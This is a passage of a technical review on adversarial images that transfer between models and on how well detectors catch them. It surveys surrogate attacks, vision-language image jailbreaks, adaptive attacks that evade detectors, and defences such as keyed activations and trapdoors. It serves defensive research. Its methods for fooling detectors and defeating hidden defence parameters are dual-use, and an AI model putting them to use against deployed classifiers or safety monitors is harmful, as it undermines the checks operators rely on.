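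Attackers can also use several surrogates. When Wang and colleagues used four convolutional networks together to prepare the momentum attack, its success rate rose from 14.5% to 32.2% against ViT and from 28.1% to 65.3% against Swin.

Published success rates also depend on how much computation the attacker uses. Zhao and colleagues found that random resizing and padding, a method from 2019, beat all the later methods of its kind when each used the same number of altered copies. In one comparison, a later method using 20 copies per step succeeded on 68.6% of pictures, while the 2019 method succeeded on 65.4% with one copy and 76.5% with 20.

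### Targets trained to resist attacks

In the last column of the table, the adversarially trained model mislabels four in ten attacked pictures, but it would probably make most of those mistakes on unaltered pictures too. Zhao and colleagues report that a similar model mislabelled 22.2% of unaltered pictures and 22.1% of those altered by the baseline attack. The near-zero rates for particular wrong labels also support this explanation.

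*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) avoids this problem by counting an attack as successful only if it changes the target's own earlier answer. It also allows much smaller changes to the image, at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. LGV, an attack that collects many variants of its surrogate by training it further, changed the answers of an ordinary ResNet-50 on 90.1% of pictures, those of an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on 2.9%, and those of the best hardened models on about 1%. Larger perturbations helped only somewhat. The only attack that exceeded 30% against the adversarially trained ResNet-50 also queries the target.

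An attacker can respond by choosing a hardened surrogate. Djilani and colleagues found that this helps against hardened targets but hurts against ordinary ones. With a hardened surrogate, one attack's success rate rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against a highly robust Swin model but fell from 49.4% to 18.0% against the ordinary ResNet-50. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) treats the choice as a game in which the attacker picks both the attack and the type of surrogate. Allowing hardened surrogates multiplied the expected loss of accuracy by 2.15 on ImageNet and by 3.73 on CIFAR-10. Tests that use only ordinary surrogates therefore understate the danger to hardened targets, though that danger remained small in RobustBlack.

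Adversarial training protects mainly against changes of about the size used in training. Sitawarin and colleagues built PubDef specifically to defend against transferred attacks, and assumed changes of at most 4. When Zhao and colleagues attacked it with changes of up to 16, the baseline succeeded on 48.7% of pictures and the strongest generator on 99.3%.

They also tried 100 pictures per method on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service whose architecture and training data are secret. Its top label changed for 55% of the baseline's pictures and 94% of the strongest generator's. Some of the new labels may still have been suitable, since a switch from one suitable label to another also counted as a success.

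### How much the choice of surrogate matters

*What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* isolates the effect of the surrogate better than the ImageNet comparisons. It covers 60 detectors of faked faces, one for every combination of six network designs, two kinds of pretraining (general photographs or face recognition) and five sets of training data. The researchers used each detector to alter 2,000 fake pictures with two attacks, changing no pixel value by more than 8, and tested the altered pictures on all the other detectors. An attack succeeded if a detector that had recognised the original fake judged the altered version authentic.

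AutoAttack, a standard combination of methods, transferred 7.2% of the time on average. The other attack, CW-EOT, optimises the perturbation at every step over small random rotations, shifts, scale changes and added noise. It transferred 19.5% of the time.

Using a source model with the same network design as the target raised AutoAttack's success rate by 22 percentage points, after adjustment for the other characteristics. For CW-EOT, shared pretraining and shared training data mattered more, adding 21 and 19 points. Companies often start from public pretrained models, so an outsider may be able to match a target's pretraining without knowing anything else about it.

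These averages apply to an attacker who picks one surrogate blindly. If the attacker could choose the best surrogate and attack for each picture, success would rise to 64.5%, even excluding surrogates that share the target's design or were trained on all its training data. But finding the best version requires feedback from the target, and repeated submissions could alert a stateful defence. An attacker who sends a single picture should expect a success rate closer to the average.

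### Models that take images and text

Some adversarial suffixes work on several language models, but *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models* (Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues, 2024) found little such transfer for images. It tested more than 40 open models that read images and text together, using single images optimised to make a model comply with harmful requests in general. The images worked on the models used to optimise them and hardly at all on others, even when the models shared a language model or an image encoder (the part that turns an image into numbers). Partial transfer occurred only between near-copies, such as successive stages of the same training run.

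Li, Zhao and colleagues reported the opposite a year later in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025), but for a different goal, getting a model to describe one picture as if it were another. Using public image encoders as surrogates, they altered the first picture until random crops of it resembled the second. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1.

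The results are compatible. An attack that makes the model misread a picture mainly has to mislead its image encoder, and Wang and colleagues note that many encoders represent pictures in similar ways because developers train them to match pictures with captions. An attack meant to get past the model's refusals must also work through a language model whose training the attacker cannot see. The more pressing transferred attack for a detector to catch in these systems is therefore a picture that the model misreads, even if the accompanying request is innocent.

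### Why attacks transfer

One family of explanations for transfer is geometric. As Djilani and colleagues summarise the argument, the adversarial examples for a given model fill large, connected, high-dimensional regions. These regions partly overlap for models trained on the same task, and an attack that lands in the overlap transfers.

If this is right, training a detector on attacks against the target, as Metzen and colleagues did, should also help it detect transferred attacks that succeed, since both lie in regions where the target makes mistakes. The benefit is smaller if the training attacks covered only a small part of those regions.

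*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues instead that natural pictures contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that help predict the label. Models trained on similar data learn many of the same patterns, so an attacker who adds the patterns of "cat" to a picture of a dog misleads them all.

In one experiment, researchers altered CIFAR-10 training pictures until a model gave each a randomly chosen label, then relabelled the pictures to match. Almost every label now looked wrong to a person. A new model trained only on these pictures still labelled about 63% of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. It could have learned this only from the alterations, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in natural pictures.

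If the perturbation consists of natural patterns, a successful transfer may give the target model much the same features as a real member of the wrong class, so scores based on distance from normal data would barely distinguish the two. The image would still combine features that don't normally occur together, for example the shape of a dog and the faint patterns of a cat. A detector could look for that conflict by comparing an ordinary model's answer with that of a model trained to ignore the faint patterns.

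The evidence on surrogates fits this second account well. Adversarial training discourages a model from relying on faint patterns, which would explain why attacks transfer so poorly between ordinary models and models trained this way, in both directions. The deepfake results suggest that both mechanisms operate. Sharing a network design helped AutoAttack most, perhaps because it gives two models similar boundaries. Sharing data helped CW-EOT, and may do so by teaching the models similar patterns. This is a conjecture, since the experiment did not examine the models' gradients or internal features.

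### Whether transfer makes an attack more visible

Zhao and colleagues scored the images from all their methods on five measures of visible change. Nearly every method designed for transfer scored worse than the baseline, although all used the same limit of 16. They conclude that transferability and stealth may conflict.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) can be converted into a typical pixel change with the formula 255 / 10^(PSNR/20). The baseline's average PSNR of 28.1 corresponds to a change of about 10 out of 255. The table lists this figure with the success rates for several methods. LPIPS uses a neural network to measure perceived difference, and lower values mean that the altered picture looks more like the original.

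| Method | Limit | Success on DenseNet-121 | Success on ViT | Typical pixel change | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 16 | 79.6% | 21.2% | 10.0 | 0.175 |
| Random resizing | 16 | 99.0% | 36.9% | 10.2 | 0.176 |
| Momentum | 16 | 85.7% | 31.4% | 14.6 | 0.290 |
| Strongest generator | 16 | 99.6% | 72.5% | 13.7 | 0.250 |
| Strongest generator | 8 | 93.5% | 22.9% | 7.4 | 0.095 |

The trade-off between transfer and visibility is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Random resizing transfers much better than the baseline and is hardly more visible on these measures. Momentum is more visible than random resizing and transfers less well. The generator with a limit of 8 beats the baseline with a limit of 16 on both targets while changing the picture less. An attacker can therefore use a better method to make the changes less visible rather than to succeed more often.

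The exception is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the features that a neural network computes from the altered images with those from the originals. Random resizing raised it from 33.8 to 66.1, and the generator scored 146.5 even at the lower limit. An attack that transfers well may also disturb the network used to compute FID, so these higher scores do not necessarily mean that people would notice the changes. The scores are still encouraging for detection, because a change that people miss may stand out in a network's features.

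Ten graduate students who knew about adversarial examples also judged 3,000 pairs of altered pictures, choosing the better-quality one or calling the two similar. They rated the generators' pictures worst. Both pictures in every pair were adversarial, so the result does not show how often a person would notice an attack.

### Identifying the method from the picture

Different methods produce recognisably different perturbations. Zhao and colleagues altered 500 photographs with each of 24 methods (the 23 and the baseline). They trained a small network to identify the method from 400 pictures per method and tested it on the other 100. It identified the correct method 60.4% of the time, compared with 4.2% for guessing, and the correct family of methods 75.6% of the time. It identified the generators' pictures perfectly but often confused the methods based on altered copies, such as random resizing.

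This shows that the picture carries information about the attack even when the detector has no information about the target. The test included no unaltered pictures, so it does not give a detection rate. Telling 24 kinds of perturbation apart is also a different task from telling a faint perturbation from camera noise. In addition, the network was trained on examples of every method it had to identify.

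The differences between methods could also hurt a detector trained on only some of them. The generators produce smooth, broad patterns, while the momentum methods produce fine-grained ones. Zhao and colleagues saw these differences affect two defences that clean pictures before classification. A cleaner trained on broad patterns cut one generator's success rate to 3.9% but let a momentum-type attack succeed 93.3% of the time. Another, which adds and removes fine noise, held the baseline attack to 13.1% but the same generator only to 62.0%.

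The target's answers contain a weaker clue. A simple classifier using only the target's top five labels identified the attack method 18.5% of the time. Some generators push nearly every image towards the same class, and almost all of one generator's images were classified as "harp". An operator learns little from a single "harp" label because people do photograph harps, and noticing a sudden run of them would require a record of earlier inputs.

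## Tests of general image detectors against transferred attacks

A complete test would craft adversarial images on one model, run them on another, select those that fooled it, and report how many of these the detector flagged at a stated false positive rate. Recent papers carry out parts of this test. Most assume that the attacker does not know about the detector, and some results they label "transfer" involve a new attack algorithm or a new target model rather than attacks made on a surrogate model.

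### Batches of attacks from other models

*USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested the same detector against attacks made on different source models. The detector used the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, while the attacks were made on two wide convolutional networks and a Swin transformer, so they were transferred attacks. Five standard algorithms generated them, changing each pixel by at most 4 on the 0-to-255 scale. The detector caught all of the attacks from every combination of source model and algorithm.

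USAD tests pictures in batches of 50 rather than one at a time. It compares each batch with a reference set of ordinary pictures, checking whether the two groups differ in how spread out their features are and how they react to random noise. To set the threshold, it repeatedly shuffles the pictures between the two groups and records how large a difference arises by chance. About 5% of ordinary batches then raise an alarm. In the transfer test, every picture in the batch was adversarial.

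Adversarial pictures are much easier to detect in batches than one at a time. Suppose they score half a standard deviation higher than ordinary pictures on average. At a 5% false positive rate, a detector that judges one picture at a time would catch about 13% of them. Averaging the scores of 50 pictures shrinks the random variation about sevenfold, so at the same false positive rate the detector would catch 97% of fully adversarial batches. A perfect score on batches is therefore weak evidence of how often the detector would catch a single picture.

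Zhou and colleagues also measured how often USAD raised an alarm when they mixed ordinary pictures in among the attacks, as the table shows. The attacks were direct, with pixel changes of up to 8.

| Adversarial share of the batch | 50 pictures | 200 pictures | 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65.0% | 88.9% | 96.1% |
| 5% | 15.0% | 31.9% | 39.6% |
| 2% | 5.0% | 9.4% | 11.1% |

With one attack among 50 pictures, USAD raised an alarm 5% of the time, the false alarm rate its threshold allows for batches with no attack. According to the paper's analysis, if the share of adversarial pictures halves, the test needs about four times as many pictures to detect them, as well as a larger reference set. This kind of test is therefore unlikely to catch a single transferred picture sent to a busy service.

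A single submission can sometimes be tested as a batch, as when a video supplies many frames. Zhou and colleagues took 40 frames from each of 65 attacked videos and detected 81.5% of the videos, with no false alarms. The test favoured the detector because it compared the altered frames with clean frames from the same class of video, and there were only two classes.

Zhou and colleagues also do not report how many of the pictures in the transfer test misled the ResNet-18, although they state that their experiments concern examples that fool the threatened model. Many may have failed, since the changes were so small and each attack took no more than five steps.

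SAMMD, an older batch test in the same comparison, did much worse on transferred attacks. It mainly tests for a shift in the average features.

| Source of the attack | AutoAttack | Plain iterative | Single-step |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (the target itself) | 99.5% | 68.9% | 61.0% |
| WideResNet-28 | 38.7% | 19.3% | 76.9% |
| WideResNet-70 | 39.8% | 20.7% | 79.2% |
| Swin | 36.5% | 30.6% | 60.0% |

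This is roughly what we would expect if the detector responds to disturbance in the target model and many transferred attacks fail to disturb it. The one attack that SAMMD still caught, the single-step attack, also transferred best in Chen and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment. USAD's results don't fit this pattern, so either its measures also pick up failed attacks, or most of the attacks succeeded and SAMMD missed them. We can't tell which without the attacks' success rate.

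When the WideResNet-28 was used both to generate the attacks and to supply the features for USAD, detection fell to 86.0% for the plain iterative attack and 95.3% for a slower optimisation attack. Attacks from the WideResNet-28 were easier to detect using the ResNet-18's features. So the choice of network for feature extraction can matter more than whether the attack is direct or transferred, and a defender can use a different network from the one deployed.

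### A new source model, and perhaps a new target

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested a detector that judges pictures one at a time. It compares a picture's neighbours in a network's feature space with its neighbours after the pixels are coarsely rounded in a way that depends on secret bits. They trained it on attacks against a ResNet-18 and tested it on attacks against FNet, a network of a different design.

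A companion experiment trained the same detectors on attacks from two algorithms and tested them on attacks from others, all made on the ResNet-18. The table compares the two experiments to show how the results changed with the source model. The first number in each cell is for attacks from the ResNet-18, and the second is for attacks from FNet. "C&W" is Carlini and Wagner's slow optimisation attack, Square is a query-based attack, and the patch attack covers part of the picture. The false positive rates are calculated from the published accuracy and detection rates, assuming that half of the test pictures were ordinary, as the figures imply.

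| Detector | C&W | Square | Patch | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaul and colleagues | 100% → 97% | 98% → 93% | 100% → 95% | 5–11% → 3–19% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 51% → 17% | 85% → 10% | 90% → 22% | 8% → 8% |
| Feature squeezing | 90% → 91% | 99% → 98% | 89% → 89% | 10% → 44% |
| MagNet | 45% → 25% | 15% → 29% | 15% → 22% | 25% → 25% |

The Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped the most. Its detection rate for the Square attack fell from 85% to 10%, barely above its false positive rate of 8%. This agrees with Lu, Chen and Yu's earlier finding that LID, another measure of distance from normal features, was ineffective against attacks from a different network. MagNet performed close to chance in both experiments, except against the C&W attack on the ResNet-18.

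Feature squeezing still caught about nine in ten attacks, but it also flagged 44% of ordinary pictures. Judged only by its detection rate, it would have looked almost unaffected by the change of model.

That jump in false positives means that something besides the attacks must have changed, because a detector with a fixed threshold and a fixed classifier flags the same share of ordinary pictures whoever prepared the attacks. The change was most likely in the classifier whose outputs feature squeezing compares. In that case the test measures detector reuse, with a threshold chosen for the ResNet-18 and applied to FNet. But the Mahalanobis detector's steady rates would fit a test in which only the source of the attacks changed. Kaul and colleagues call the experiment "cross-model generalization" and also speak of resilience to "model transfer attacks", so it is unclear from their wording which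 kind of test they ran.

The results table does not include the attacks' success rates. If the Mahalanobis detector was applied to the ResNet-18 and most attacks from FNet failed there, many of its misses were harmless, but if the attacks succeeded, the detector was nearly useless. The new detector's high detection rates are easier to interpret. It caught almost all the attacks, so it must have caught most of the successful ones, however many there were. Its weakness is its false positive rate, which was about 19% in the Square test but only about 3% in the patch test. An operator would need to know why the rate varies so much before choosing a threshold.

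Kaul and colleagues also tested the detector on images meant to mislead two models that take both images and text, LLaVA-1.5 and a version of Qwen. They describe the attacker as depending on transfer, because companies often offer such models only through an interface. The detector used features from CLIP, a public image encoder, and classified 83% to 91% of the images correctly across three collections of photographs. This is encouraging because attacks on image encoders can transfer well to commercial models, but Kaul and colleagues again don't report how often the images misled either model.

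### Ready-made attacks and unfamiliar algorithms

DAmageNet is a public collection of ImageNet photographs altered to mislead many different models, so an attacker can download an image and submit it without preparing anything. Yang and colleagues used the collection to test FeatureLens, the detector that computes 51 numbers from the image without using the target model.

The most useful results are for detectors trained on other attacks, because both the source model and the attack algorithm are then new to the detector. After training on an iterative attack, the three versions of FeatureLens correctly classified 97.0%, 90.4% and 91.9% of a balanced set of DAmageNet and ordinary pictures. After training on the C&W attack, the figures were 88.8%, 86.2% and 89.8%. Two detectors that rely on the target model's behaviour scored between 84.9% and 86.3% on the same tests. FeatureLens, which is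 input-based, was usually better, as one might hope for transferred attacks, though its lowest score, 86.2%, was within their range.

The AUCs were much higher than these accuracies suggest. The version that classified 86.2% of pictures correctly had an AUC of 0.992, which would normally allow an accuracy of around 95%. The detector ranked adversarial pictures above ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the threshold it had learned from the C&W attack was wrong for DAmageNet. The same mismatch appears in Kaul and colleagues' tests on LLaVA, where the AUC was 0.99 but the accuracy was 89.5%. Defenders can't adjust the threshold for an attack they haven't seen, but they can avoid part of the problem by setting it on ordinary pictures alone, for a chosen false positive rate. Reporting the detection rate at such a threshold would have been more informative.

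Yang and colleagues did not check whether the DAmageNet pictures misled a particular target model. That matters less here than for a model-based detector, because FeatureLens gives a picture the same score whether or not the attack works. If the altered photographs had been resized or saved differently from the ordinary ones, a detector built on fine detail could have learned to recognise the processing rather than the attack. The paper describes DAmageNet as reserved for testing, yet also reports detectors trained on it. The cross-attack results above don't depend on those detectors.

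FeatureLens was also tested on images that others had designed to make vision-language models comply with harmful requests. Its accuracy was 86.8% when pixel changes were limited to 16 and 98.2% when there was no limit. These results are better evidence that large changes are easy to detect than that FeatureLens catches transferred attacks, because Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues found that images of this kind hardly ever work on models other than those used to make them.

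NeuroTrace, the detector that turns the target's activity into a graph, did well on a different test. Ben Hmida and colleagues trained it on three attacks that use the target's gradients and tested it on three that don't, then did the reverse. This "cross-threat transfer", as they call it, mainly tests whether the detector can handle unfamiliar attack algorithms, because it monitored the same ResNet-20 throughout.

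One of the gradient-free attacks, the structure-invariant attack, is designed to make pictures that transfer between models. The detector trained only on gradient-based attacks caught all of these pictures, with a false positive rate of about 3%. However, the paper does not name a surrogate model used to prepare the pictures or count how many of them fooled the ResNet-20, so the result does not show whether the detector catches attacks that successfully transfer from another model.

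The cross-threat test appears to have been small, since every figure in its results matches a set of 30 adversarial and 30 ordinary pictures. A precision of 96.77%, for example, is 30 correct flags and one false alarm. Thirty ordinary pictures are too few to measure a false-alarm rate of 1%, let alone 0.1%. Even with no false alarms, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 10%. The limit on pixel changes was also nearly five times that in the main studies of transfer. The results support the idea that different attacks disturb the network in similar ways, but only for very large disturbances.

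A separate table in the NeuroTrace paper labels each row "Transfer" and reports detection rates of 99.5% or more. The training data for that experiment included every attack used in the test, so the results don't measure transfer in any of the three senses. Ben Hmida and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment shows only how well one detector detects several known attacks.

Kaul and colleagues ran a better test of algorithms designed to transfer, though they did not move the attacks to a different model. They used a method that shuffles and rotates blocks of the picture, which had transferred very well in Wang and colleagues' comparison. On CIFAR-10 pictures attacked using a ResNet-18, their own detector caught 91% at a false positive rate of about 1%. A 2023 detector that scores a picture under repeated perturbations caught 88% at about 4%. The Mahalanobis detector caught 55% at about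 10%, and MagNet caught 25% at about 2%.

On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis detector flagged every picture, including ordinary ones, so it caught 100% of the attacks but with a precision of only 50%. Researchers who propose a new detector often have to run competing methods with settings that don't suit the data, so a baseline's poor result is weaker evidence than a failure that its own creators report.

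The better recent detectors catch many attacks from unfamiliar sources, including some designed to transfer. All of these tests assume that the attacker did not try to evade the detector.

### Carlini and Wagner's ten detectors

In 2017, Carlini and Wagner examined what happens when that assumption fails. They began with an unaware attacker, who used their own optimisation attack.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one detector, a neural network trained on examples of attacks, caught 98.5% of the adversarial pictures at this first level. Against a fully informed attacker, its detection rate fell to zero. To evade it, the attacker made changes to the pictures that were only about 10% larger than those needed to mislead the classifier alone.

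Some detectors that worked on digits failed on photographs, even when the attacker had not prepared for them. On CIFAR-10, a detection rate of 70% came with a false positive rate of 40%. At those rates, if 100 of a million daily inputs were attacks, the operator would catch 70 of them and wrongly flag about 400,000 ordinary pictures.

Carlini and Wagner traced part of the gap between the datasets to quirks of MNIST. Its digits sit on a black background, so the pixels near the border are almost always black. Standard attacks change some of those pixels, and a detector can score well just by checking whether the border is black. Photographs have no such empty regions, and a fully informed attacker can avoid changing the border. Carlini and Wagner concluded that detectors working directly on pixel values were too weak, and that researchers should stop relying on MNIST alone.

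An attacker who knew how the detectors worked could defeat all ten. The hardest to defeat was Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure, which runs the network many times with random units switched off. On CIFAR-10, defeating it took changes several times larger than those needed to mislead an undefended model. The changes were still hard to see, because very small ones were enough to mislead the undefended model.

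The design-aware test, in which the attacker works on their own copy of the defence, is closer to transfer. Carlini and Wagner found that pictures that fooled the copy also fooled the original, though they needed larger changes than when the attacker had access to the original. Detectors trained for the same task on similar data evidently have similar weaknesses, as classifiers do.

Some defences in the study built the detector into the classifier by giving it an extra output class for adversarial pictures. The attacker's copy then has to stand in for the whole defended model, including the detector, so the transferred attack comes from someone who has prepared for detection. This is a harder test than any of the recent experiments, in which the attacker was unaware of the detector and used a new source model.

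### The defeat of MagNet

Meng and Chen published MagNet the same year, and it seemed to answer this problem. They accepted that a fully informed attacker might win, and tried instead to keep the defense's details secret. The defender could train a pool of different autoencoders and pick one at random for each picture, so the attacker would not know which one to evade.

Carlini and Wagner replied with another paper later in 2017. They trained their own autoencoders, searched for images that got past all of them, and then tested those images on MagNet itself. The attack almost always succeeded on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, with changes only slightly larger than those needed to fool an undefended classifier.

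Choosing an autoencoder at random from the pool failed because the autoencoders were too similar. An image that gets past several independently trained autoencoders is likely to get past another of the same kind, for the same reason that attacks on classifiers transfer better when they are made using several surrogate models. Keeping a detector's parameters secret helps only if different parameters lead to substantially different decisions.

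### Detector-aware tests in 2026

Nine years later, Zhou and colleagues repeated the fully informed attack on PFD, a recent per-image detector that also relies on random perturbations. The attacker optimised each CIFAR-10 picture for 200 steps to mislead the classifier, avoid the detector and keep the change small. PFD caught none of the pictures. USAD flagged 44.8% of batches of 50 pictures when the attacks were tailored to it in the same way.

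USAD did much better against another fully informed attacker, who used an iterative method with pixel changes of up to 4. It flagged 81.8% of batches of 10 and all batches of 30 or more. This is probably because the changes were larger than in the first test, which made them easier to detect. The changes in the first test had an average Euclidean distance of 0.072, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Changing every pixel by the full 4 would give a distance of about 0.87, twelve times as much.

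The first attacker had the target classifier, so they could use tiny changes that pushed each picture only just past the classifier's boundary. Such a picture will often fail to fool another model, whose boundary lies somewhere else. An attacker working from a surrogate normally has to change the picture more, which gives the detector a larger change to find. PFD's 0% is therefore a fair estimate for an attacker who has the target model, but probably too pessimistic for one who doesn't.

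Kaul and colleagues gave their attacker everything except the secret bits that control the rounding. The attacker searched for images that worked well on average across many possible settings of those bits, much as Carlini and Wagner had used a group of autoencoders. Detection stayed between 84% and 90% on three sets of small images, compared with about 97% for most attacks designed without regard to the detector. This secret appears to have protected the detector far better than MagNet's did.

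The attack may have been weaker than it could have been, though. It was designed to keep the picture's features close to those of the original, both with and without the rounding. The detector instead computes six numbers from the mismatch between the two sets of neighbours and passes them to a trained classifier. Keeping all the features close also makes the label harder to change, since changing it requires the features to move. A more direct attack would train a copy of the whole detector with different secret bits and search for pictures that the copy accepts. Until somebody tries this, the 84% is best read as the result of one particular attack, not as the level of protection against a determined attacker.

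The papers that introduced NeuroTrace and FeatureLens report no test of this kind, though Ben Hmida and colleagues call it a crucial next step.

### What a high score against unaware attackers is worth

A high detection rate against attackers who don't know about the detector shows that it can find the traces left by the attack algorithms tested. This is useful in practice because many attackers will run published code or download a ready-made picture, and a detector that stops them makes attacks take more effort. If the test used an unfamiliar surrogate and an unfamiliar algorithm, a high detection rate also suggests that the detector has learned something more general than the traces of one attack.

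A high score against unaware attackers doesn't show that an attack must leave the traces the detector looks for. The detector that went from 98.5% to zero had found a real regularity in the adversarial pictures, but the attacker could easily remove it. Two detectors with the same score against unaware attackers can differ greatly in how hard they are to evade, as Feinman and colleagues' uncertainty measure showed.

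A transferred attack succeeds only if the picture both misleads the real target and evades the real detector. Suppose 60% of an attacker's pictures mislead the target, and a detector catches 95% of those when the attacker ignores it. Then 3% of the pictures mislead the target undetected. Now suppose the attacker trains a copy of the detector and makes pictures that evade it, and 80% of these also evade the original. If evading the original is independent of misleading the target, and preparing for the detector doesn't make the pictures less misleading, 48% mislead the target undetected. Both assumptions favor the attacker, because avoiding a detector restricts which changes the attacker can make. None of the 2026 experiments measures how much this restriction reduces transfer.

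The answer probably differs between the two types of detector. To copy a detector that uses the target's features, the attacker must substitute a surrogate's features, and the copy may be poor. A detector such as FeatureLens needs only the image, so it works the same way regardless of an attack's source, but it is also easy to reproduce. If the defender uses a published version, the attacker can test each image on the same detector before sending it, and is then unsure only whether the image will fool the target.

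## Detectors built for attacks from a known source model

The detectors described so far look for signs that somebody has manipulated an input. A defender can also look for signs of the model that the attacker worked on. The defender needs a good idea of which model that is, and may have one if, for instance, someone stole an earlier version of the target or bought a device that runs a copy of it. The defender can then make the deployed model differ from the attacker's in ways that expose the attack.

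### Giving every copy its own limits

Manufacturers often install the same classifier in many devices. An attacker can't experiment on the camera in a bank vault, but may be able to buy a cheap home camera that runs the same network. To stop attacks from carrying over, *Sitatapatra* (Shumailov, Gao and colleagues, 2019) gives each copy of the network a secret key made up of a polynomial and a threshold. Training penalises every activation for which the polynomial exceeds the threshold, so ordinary pictures rarely produce such "taboo" values. In use, a detector checks the activations at each convolutional layer and raises an alarm when it finds a taboo value. The key also sets random constants that scale parts of the network, which should make attacks transfer less often.

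In the main tests, the attacker's copy had the rule 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6 and the target had 0.1x² − x + 2 < 3, where x is an activation. Activations in such networks normally cannot be negative, so the first rule permits values up to about 0.28 and the second permits values up to about 10.9. With these keys, each rule only sets an upper limit on activations, and the target's limit is high. An attack that disturbs the target only mildly should therefore go undetected.

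The results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 agree with this. The table gives pixel changes as a share of the full range, calculated from the reported Euclidean distances. The detector flagged fewer than 1% of ordinary pictures, and the target model mislabelled about 6% of them.

| Attack prepared on the other copy | Typical pixel change | Mislabelled by the target | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative (PGD), 50 steps | 1.9% | 39% | 0.3% |
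| DeepFool, 50 steps | 1.6% | 23% | 7.6% |
| Single-step, limit 0.10 | 8.7% | 70% | 20.1% |
| Single-step, limit 0.15 | 12.8% | 76% | 93.0% |
| C&W, smaller steps | 18.2% | 79% | 95.5% |
| C&W, larger steps | 32.2% | 88% | 96.1% |

The results support a detection rate above 95% on this network only for very large changes, although Shumailov and colleagues report that rate for all adversarial samples. The C&W attack normally looks for small perturbations, but here it took such big steps that the changes would be easy to see. The small iterative attack misled the target on more than a third of the pictures, and the detector caught almost none of these. With the single-step attack at the lower limit, at least 49% of all pictures misled the target undetected. On a small network for handwritten digits, the detector missed every iterative attack and every single-step attack that changed pixels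 by up to 35% of their range. When the limit was 60%, it caught only 22% of the single-step attacks.

The keys must also differ enough. Attacks prepared on a copy with the rule 2x² + 4x + 5 < 6 worked almost equally well on one with 2x² + 3x + 5 < 6, as expected given that the two ceilings are close, at about 0.22 and 0.28. An attacker who knows the design might not need the key, because they could penalize strong activations during their search to find a picture that stays under any plausible ceiling. Shumailov and colleagues did not test this.

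The system can also help identify which copy an attacker used. A simple classifier picked the right key out of four for 72% of single-step attacks and 40% of a mixture of attacks, compared with 25% for random guessing. A manufacturer could use this to find a compromised device, much as Snare traces optimised prompts. The system adds between 0.6% and 7.5% to the computation.

### Planting a weakness for attackers to find

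A defender can go further and decide in advance what an attack on the network will look like. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2019) do this with "trapdoors" in *Gotta Catch 'Em All*. The defender chooses a label to protect and a faint pattern, such as a small square in the corner of the picture, then blends the pattern into some of the training pictures and gives those pictures the protected label. In the experiments, the pattern supplied 10% of each affected pixel, so a pixel of 0.50 under a pattern value of 1.00 became 0.55. The network learns to associate the pattern with the label, and an attacker searching for an easy way to produce that label tends to find this planted shortcut.

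The defender records the average activations of pictures that contain the pattern. This average is the trapdoor's signature, S. With g(x) for the activations of a new picture x, the detector computes

cos(g(x), S) = g(x) · S / (‖g(x)‖ ‖S‖),

which is 1 when the two point in the same direction, and flags x if the result exceeds a threshold.

With a trapdoor for every label, the detector caught at least 94% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5%, across four classification tasks and six attack algorithms. Accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by at most about one percentage point. But the attacker prepared all of these attacks on the network with the trapdoors. Whether the detector also catches transferred attacks depends on whether the surrogate model has the same trapdoors.

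A surrogate model can acquire a trapdoor by accident. When Shan and colleagues trained a surrogate on the outputs of a protected traffic-sign classifier, it learned the trapdoor too, and the detector caught more than 95% of the attacks prepared on it. They also removed the trapdoor from a copy of the classifier and prepared attacks on that copy. The detector flagged only 7.4% of these, barely above its 5% false positive rate, but the attacks rarely worked. Across three tasks, they produced the intended wrong label on the protected network at most 6.7% of the time. Attacks prepared on the original network, which was trained without a trapdoor, succeeded at most 3% of the time.

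These low success rates are only mildly reassuring. The attacker used standard algorithms rather than ones designed for transfer, and tried to cause one particular wrong label, which is much harder with a transferred attack than causing any wrong label. If a better algorithm produced a successful attack from a clean surrogate, the trapdoor detector would probably miss it.

Nicholas Carlini later helped Shan and colleagues test trapdoors against attackers who prepare for them. One of his attacks uses the exact signature to search for a picture that fools the classifier but produces activations as far from the signature as possible. On handwritten digits, it succeeded and escaped detection nearly 90% of the time. Computing the signature from a random 5% of the units reduced this to 40%. Another attack, which also broke the basic defence, estimates the signature from ordinary adversarial examples,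 so the attacker needs the network but doesn't need to know the planted pattern.

### Two models with different weaknesses

A detector can run two models and raise an alarm when they disagree, which requires neither a key nor a planted pattern. But models trained for the same task often make the same mistakes, so Adam, Smirnov and colleagues (2019), in *Reducing Adversarial Example Transferability Using Gradient Regularization*, train a pair of models to have different weaknesses. Their proposed detector flags an input x when |M₁(x) − M₂(x)| exceeds a threshold, where M₁(x) and M₂(x) are the two models' outputs.

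Suppose f and g are the two models' confidence in the correct label. An attacker lowers f by taking a small step of size ε against its gradient. To a first approximation, this changes g by

−ε ∇f · ∇g.

If the two gradients are perpendicular, their dot product is zero and the second model's confidence stays the same. Adam and colleagues add a training term that pushes the gradients towards being perpendicular. On handwritten digits, the average cosine between them fell from 0.21 to 0.002, and accuracy fell by about 0.2 percentage points.

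They then prepared attacks on each model and tried them on its partner. With an iterative attack that made unusually large changes, 27% to 31% of the attacks transferred between ordinary pairs, compared with 12% to 13% between perpendicular pairs. For the C&W attack, the rate was between 4% and 5% for ordinary pairs and about 2% for perpendicular pairs.

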